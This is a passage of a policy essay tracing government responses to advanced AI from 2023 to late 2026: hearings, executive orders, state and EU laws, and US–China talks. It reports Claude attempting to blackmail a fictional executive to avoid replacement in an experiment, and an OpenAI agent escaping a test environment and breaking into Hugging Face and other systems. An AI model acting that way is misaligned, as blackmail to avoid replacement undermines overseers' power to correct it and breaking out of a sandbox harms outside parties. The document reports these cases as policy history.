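Donelan's answer was ChatGPT, whose release she called "a Sputnik moment for humanity", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. She was introducing a new institute and had reason to be dramatic, but the timing supports her. GPT-3 had been available since 2020 without prompting a similar government response, whereas the White House commitments, Biden's order and the summit all came within a year of ChatGPT. In Europe, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, notes that the first draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, and mentions the rapid spread of generative AI in the same discussion.

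ChatGPT's effect on governments is hard to isolate because much else happened in the same months. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training more powerful models, and in May many leading AI scientists signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Congress held hearings. Officials may have reacted to ChatGPT directly, or it may have led scientists to speak up and journalists to listen, and officials may then have followed them. fjcl's argument about the Overton window would predict the second route, but the dates alone can't show which one occurred.

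The content of the measures is a bit more helpful in showing what influenced governments. Someone who tries a chatbot for an afternoon may well start to worry about cheating, jobs and false information, but is much less likely to think of self-replication or a model that escapes oversight through deception. Those ideas came from people who had worked on AI risk for years, and by 2023 the White House commitments and Biden's order included them. The EU's recital later repeated the Bletchley phrase about control and alignment word for word. These specialists therefore explain a lot of what governments wrote, though ChatGPT probably explains why they acted in 2023.

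Neither explains the chip controls, which came before ChatGPT and were motivated by an older rivalry. Britain is also a partial exception. Its ministers had promised in 2021 to take AGI seriously, which may be one reason they moved so fast once the public was interested.

### The dispute over an inattentive humanity

In November 2023 Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI risk and forecasting, argued on the EA Forum that these events had refuted the "assumption of an inattentive humanity", his name for a belief common among people worried about AI. In many stories about AI catastrophe, society overlooks the danger and disaster follows unless a small group of safety researchers intervenes. One example was a 2022 scenario by Marius Hobbhahn in which people forget serious AI accidents as quickly as they forget an oil spill. Stefan Schubert had objected at the time that oil spills are familiar,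 while an accident with a new and poorly understood technology would make people fear what came next.

Barnett thought 2023 had proved Schubert right. Governments had reacted while AI was still fairly harmless and had tiny economic effects, so he expected them to react much more strongly as it grew more powerful. He put a 60–90% probability on the United States adopting, before 2035, safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. He argued that substantial regulation would probably come by default, so effective altruists should spend less effort demanding it and more making it good. He worried more about hasty, badly designed rules than about a lack of rules.

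Many commenters accepted that governments had done more than expected. Several still thought Barnett had drawn the wrong lesson, because the measures hadn't "just happened" but had taken a huge amount of work by the AI safety community. One concluded that this work should expand. Another replied that China offered a test of this, since fear of AI catastrophe had less influence there. China had still regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and in 2023 it required developers of generative AI to evaluate their training data and test their models' outputs. The same commenter thought that people worried about catastrophe had, however, influenced the key parts of Biden's order.

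Other critics doubted that the measures were worth much. One found the Bletchley Declaration "super vague" and thought it barely mentioned control. Another pointed to the oil, drug and tobacco industries, which had swayed their regulators for decades. A third said that little short of a halt to AI development would much reduce their alarm unless people understood AI as well as engineers understand other dangerous projects. A technical objection to Barnett's forecast was that nobody yet had tests that could reliably catch a deceptive model, so a law requiring them might achieve very little.

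Barnett answered that his claim was about the direction of policy and that he did not think current measures were sufficient. When critics asked what would happen without the safety community, he said this was hardly worth predicting, since the community would almost certainly intervene. That is a reasonable way to forecast, but it removes most of the meaning of "by default". If governments adopt rules because people campaign for them, a reader who follows his advice and stops campaigning may help make the forecast false.

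By the end of 2024 he was clearly right about government attention. Politicians talked about advanced AI in public, governments published reports on its dangers and set up technical institutes, and the EU had passed legislation on general-purpose models. These developments roughly match four of the six signs that Gooen had listed for Peter Wildeford.

His prediction of substantial regulation looked less secure. Europe had passed a serious law, which supported his prediction, but its requirements for these models had not yet taken effect. Congress had passed nothing comparable. The main federal requirement for American developers was to file reports, and it depended on an order from Biden that the next president could cancel alone. By the end of January 2025, a new order in the Federal Register (2025) referred to Biden's as revoked.

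Europe and China began regulating AI without much prompting from people who feared catastrophe, which suggests that some regulation was coming anyway, mostly of particular uses. Nobody can know what governments would have done in 2023 without the campaigners, but the provisions on self-replication, deception and loss of control, which bore most directly on AGI, are the hardest to imagine governments writing on their own.

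## 2025 and 2026: more concern, few binding limits

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so companies no longer had to tell the government about their largest training runs. His administration treated AI mainly as a contest with China. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a federal government worried that rules would discourage AI development, and international meetings that had shifted focus from safety to investment, adoption and national sovereignty.

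For much of 2025, the main fight in Washington over AI law was about whether to stop states from regulating it. The Senate voted 99–1 against blocking state AI laws, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025), and Trump then backed another attempt. In December, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed only one AI law that Congress had enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with publishing intimate images without consent.

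### The hearing of June 2025

Congress returned to AGI on 25 June 2025, when the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, opened by declaring a new Cold War, according to the official transcript, House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). The senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, then played a clip from *The Matrix*, explained what AGI was, and said he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to share human values and obey human laws. He wanted nobody to release American or Chinese AI until they knew it was safe.

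Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told the committee that the United States was in two races, the familiar one with China for commercial and military advantage and another towards superintelligence. He called the second "humanity against time" because people might lose control of the result. He asked for a classified programme to measure that risk, and for narrow talks with Beijing if uncontrollable systems seemed close. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*.

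The third witness was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. He said that "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre, might be possible to build by late 2026 or early 2027. He also described an experiment in which his company's model, Claude, tried to blackmail a fictional executive who was about to replace it. This testimony to Congress was very close to the announcement Gooen had imagined. Krishnamoorthi pressed Clark about a similar experiment, but the chairman asked him about chip exports and how to welcome innovators from abroad.

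### What lawmakers believed

One committee is a poor sample of Congress, but in January 2026 a LessWrong writer published an attempt to cover every member, which cost a few hundred dollars. The writer used Claude to search the web for each member's public statements on AI, and an OpenAI model to score them on how seriously the member took AGI, how much they worried about a risk to humanity, and how far competition with China drove their views. About 20 members, roughly 4% of Congress, took AGI seriously. The search found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members. Views on whether to take AGI seriously did not split by party, although most of those who worried most about a risk to humanity were Democrats.

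The count could be too low or too high. Because it relies on public statements, it misses any member who worries only in private, the kind of person fjcl described in 2021. Some of the quotes are also weak evidence of belief in AGI. One congressman made the list for saying that AI was likely to be among the century's most consequential technologies, which many people believe without having thought about AGI. The writer checked many quotes by hand and found few errors, but warned that the scores were noisy.

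The list names 21 people, and the writer described seven of them as concerned only or mostly with winning the race. So a third of the few members who took AGI seriously did not obviously want to restrain anyone in America.

There is better evidence from Britain on whether ignorance was the obstacle, because ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, began briefing lawmakers there in late 2024. García Martínez reported in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that by mid-May 2025 she had met more than 70, with just over a third from the House of Commons, a similar share from the Lords and the rest from the devolved legislatures. Most of their staff knew little or nothing about AI. They often told her that they wanted to learn more but lacked the time. An MP typically has only three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents'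 problems.

By its own count, ControlAI has now briefed more than 150 parliamentarians and the Prime Minister's office, and more than 100 lawmakers support its campaign. That is a high rate of agreement for such an alarming message. But the group could only brief people who agreed to meet it, and those willing to spend an hour hearing about extinction are probably easier to persuade than those who don't reply. The first 70 or so parliamentarians it briefed included about 25 of the 650 MPs.

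Ignorance was therefore part of the explanation, at least among ordinary members and their staff, and a conversation could reduce it. It explains ministers' behaviour less well, since the House of Lords Library notes that both the current and previous British governments had acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI and supported work to reduce it. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, the campaign did lead to a legislative proposal, the first in Britain to recognise superintelligence as a national security threat.

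### Mythos and Hugging Face

According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the Trump administration dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months, but its statements and actions changed remarkably after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model has exceptional hacking abilities, and Anthropic said it had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

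Nine days later a House subcommittee held a roundtable on AI, described in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an account reproduced by Representative Min's office. Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the AI race meant "engineering our own destruction". One panellist told the lawmakers he didn't think AI would kill them, but wanted the government to fund safety research anyway. Maxwell Frost, a Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put sensible guardrails in place.

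On 13 May, 35 members of the House, 19 Republicans and 16 Democrats, wrote to the National Cyber Director. Most of the letter, from Representative Latta's office (2026), is about who should receive and check a flood of reports about software flaws, and how to get fixes to hospitals or power companies that run old systems. The sixth of its seven requests is for a process to spot sudden jumps in AI models' abilities, including in AI research itself, because a model that helps build its successor could leave the government much less time to respond. The members did not ask for limits on training such a model. They wanted a voluntary framework under which companies would give trusted defenders early access.

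In June Trump signed a similar order. It let developers give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that it gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Officials finished the testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

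In practice the administration seems to have gone beyond the voluntary scheme. It reportedly opposed Anthropic's plan to give more customers access to Mythos, and in August a group of senators asked which legal authorities it was using to restrict access to models (Senator Warner's office, 2026). They argued in their letter that a predictable process needed a statute (Senator Schiff's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). So companies did face some constraint, under rules the public couldn't read, but it applied to who could use a model after the company had built it.

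The next shock involved a model that was not available to customers. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes how an OpenAI agent, running partly on an internal prototype, escaped from a test environment and broke into several outside systems, including one belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI took responsibility and said it had deliberately left safeguards off during the test.

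By September, Senator John Kennedy had a bill for an AI kill switch, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill, but none of these proposals had a date for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Eleven other AI bills had cleared committee over the summer without reaching the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed part of the deadlock to Trump, who still opposed regulation.

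Five years after Gooen's post, OpenAI, which was openly trying to build AGI, was urging Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that the company also wanted global standards, even if they slowed progress in AI. The president was resisting binding rules.

Trump responded with a one-page accord that he called "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it at the White House on 29 September. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. In early December the companies accepted deadlines of 31 December for each to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor, and 31 January 2027 for each to have minimum internal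 standards. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. As a result, a search of American documents for signs of concern about superintelligence will now return many results, most of them about ordinary AI.

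### The position in December 2026

No federal law limited the development of frontier models in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three serious proposals at the time. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. By contrast, a June draft called the Great American AI Act included a three-year block on state laws about model development, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

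Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalizing what the Trump administration already did. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before even internal use. It would also let officials limit how fast a model's capabilities grow, or the inputs to its development. These rules would cover the kind of company Gooen worried about, one that keeps its best model to itself.

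The government could issue emergency halt orders almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced in October 2025 that the company aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If Congress had passed the act in the week it appeared, most of it would have taken effect around June 2028, three months after OpenAI's target.

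By this point, companies were speaking plainly about the risks. Basu reported that Anthropic warned investors in a leaked prospectus for its share sale that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Prospectuses routinely list many kinds of risk, but very few list this one.

The binding rules came from California and the European Union. California passed a frontier AI transparency law in autumn 2025, which Representative Matsui's office (2025) called the first of its kind. From 2026 it required major developers to explain how they planned to reduce catastrophic risks. In 2026 the state added a system of independent organisations to assess new frontier models and a register of AI auditors, due by 2029. LaCasse notes that neither new law requires a kill switch. From August 2026 the European Commission could enforce its rules on the makers of general-purpose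 models. California and Europe both make companies explain and manage their risks, but neither forbids them from trying to build AGI.

In China, the economic planning agency said on 3 November that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng. That month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought this was the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay had no legal force, but it seems unlikely that *Qiushi* would have published it in 2021.

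The United States and China also began the dialogue Beall had asked for in 2025. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match almost word for word, except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the leaders signed no formal agreement on AI.

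They met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks.

### Gooen's six signs, five years on

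Gooen's list from 2021 asked only for attention, and governments now pass most of it.

- **Politicians talk about AGI in public.** They do. Krishnamoorthi explained it to a House committee on 25 June 2025.
- **CIA or NSA staff turn up at AGI meetups and ask questions.** There is no public evidence.
- **Security or military professionals engage with the companies and with the people who worry.** The first half is clear. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed the December 2026 deadlines with six companies. Public evidence of similar contact with the worriers is much thinner.
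- **Early legislation singles out AGI or general-purpose AI.** The EU did this in 2024 and California in 2025.
- **Agencies write detailed reports on possible scenarios.** Britain's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030 in October 2023.
- **Governments hire AGI specialists.** In April 2024 the US AI Safety Institute made Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, its head of AI safety.

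Such signs can be fragile. The institute in the last example has since changed its name twice and dropped "safety" from it. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the institute's independence.

### Misuse, rivals and the attempt itself

The list doesn't cover what officials are worried about, which by 2026 mattered more than whether they were worried. They might worry that somebody will misuse AI or that a rival will get to AGI first, or they might object to anyone trying to build it at all.

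Concern about misuse explains most of what Washington did in 2026. The letter from the 35 members, the June order and the restrictions on Mythos were largely about keeping hacking tools away from attackers and getting them to defenders. A government worried about misuse may delay a model's release or limit which customers get it. But that worry gives it no particular reason to stop a company from building a stronger model, and it may want one for its own defenders.

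Fear of a rival makes officials more eager for companies to try to build AGI. Thomas Mahnken, the remaining witness at the June 2025 hearing, warned that the United States could lose to China if it let fear slow it down. Someone who thinks this way would welcome an American company's announcement that it is building AGI, and would welcome it more the more believable it was. More members of Congress could therefore come to believe in AGI without wanting to restrain the companies. Even Luciana Berger, who leads the British campaign against superintelligence in the House of Lords, complained to Fortune (2026) that Britain was falling behind in AI development and needed to keep at least a tiny stake.

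Few officials objected to the attempt to build AGI itself, but more did than before. Sanders's ban and the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth both apply to American companies whether or not China is ahead. The Hugging Face break-in helped the case of the officials who objected because it fitted neither of the other worries. It involved no criminal or foreign power, the prototype was not for sale, and the break-in began during the developer's own testing, where a rule about releases would not have applied.

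Gooen's fear that a company would build AGI and use it to take power was still a minority concern. The closest concern in the 2026 debate was that companies would regulate themselves badly. On 16 September, in a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026), an advocacy group for AI regulation, and its allies asked for standards that the government would set and enforce, saying that technology companies could not be trusted to write their own rules. On 29 September, the companies signed an accord that left them to write their own rules.
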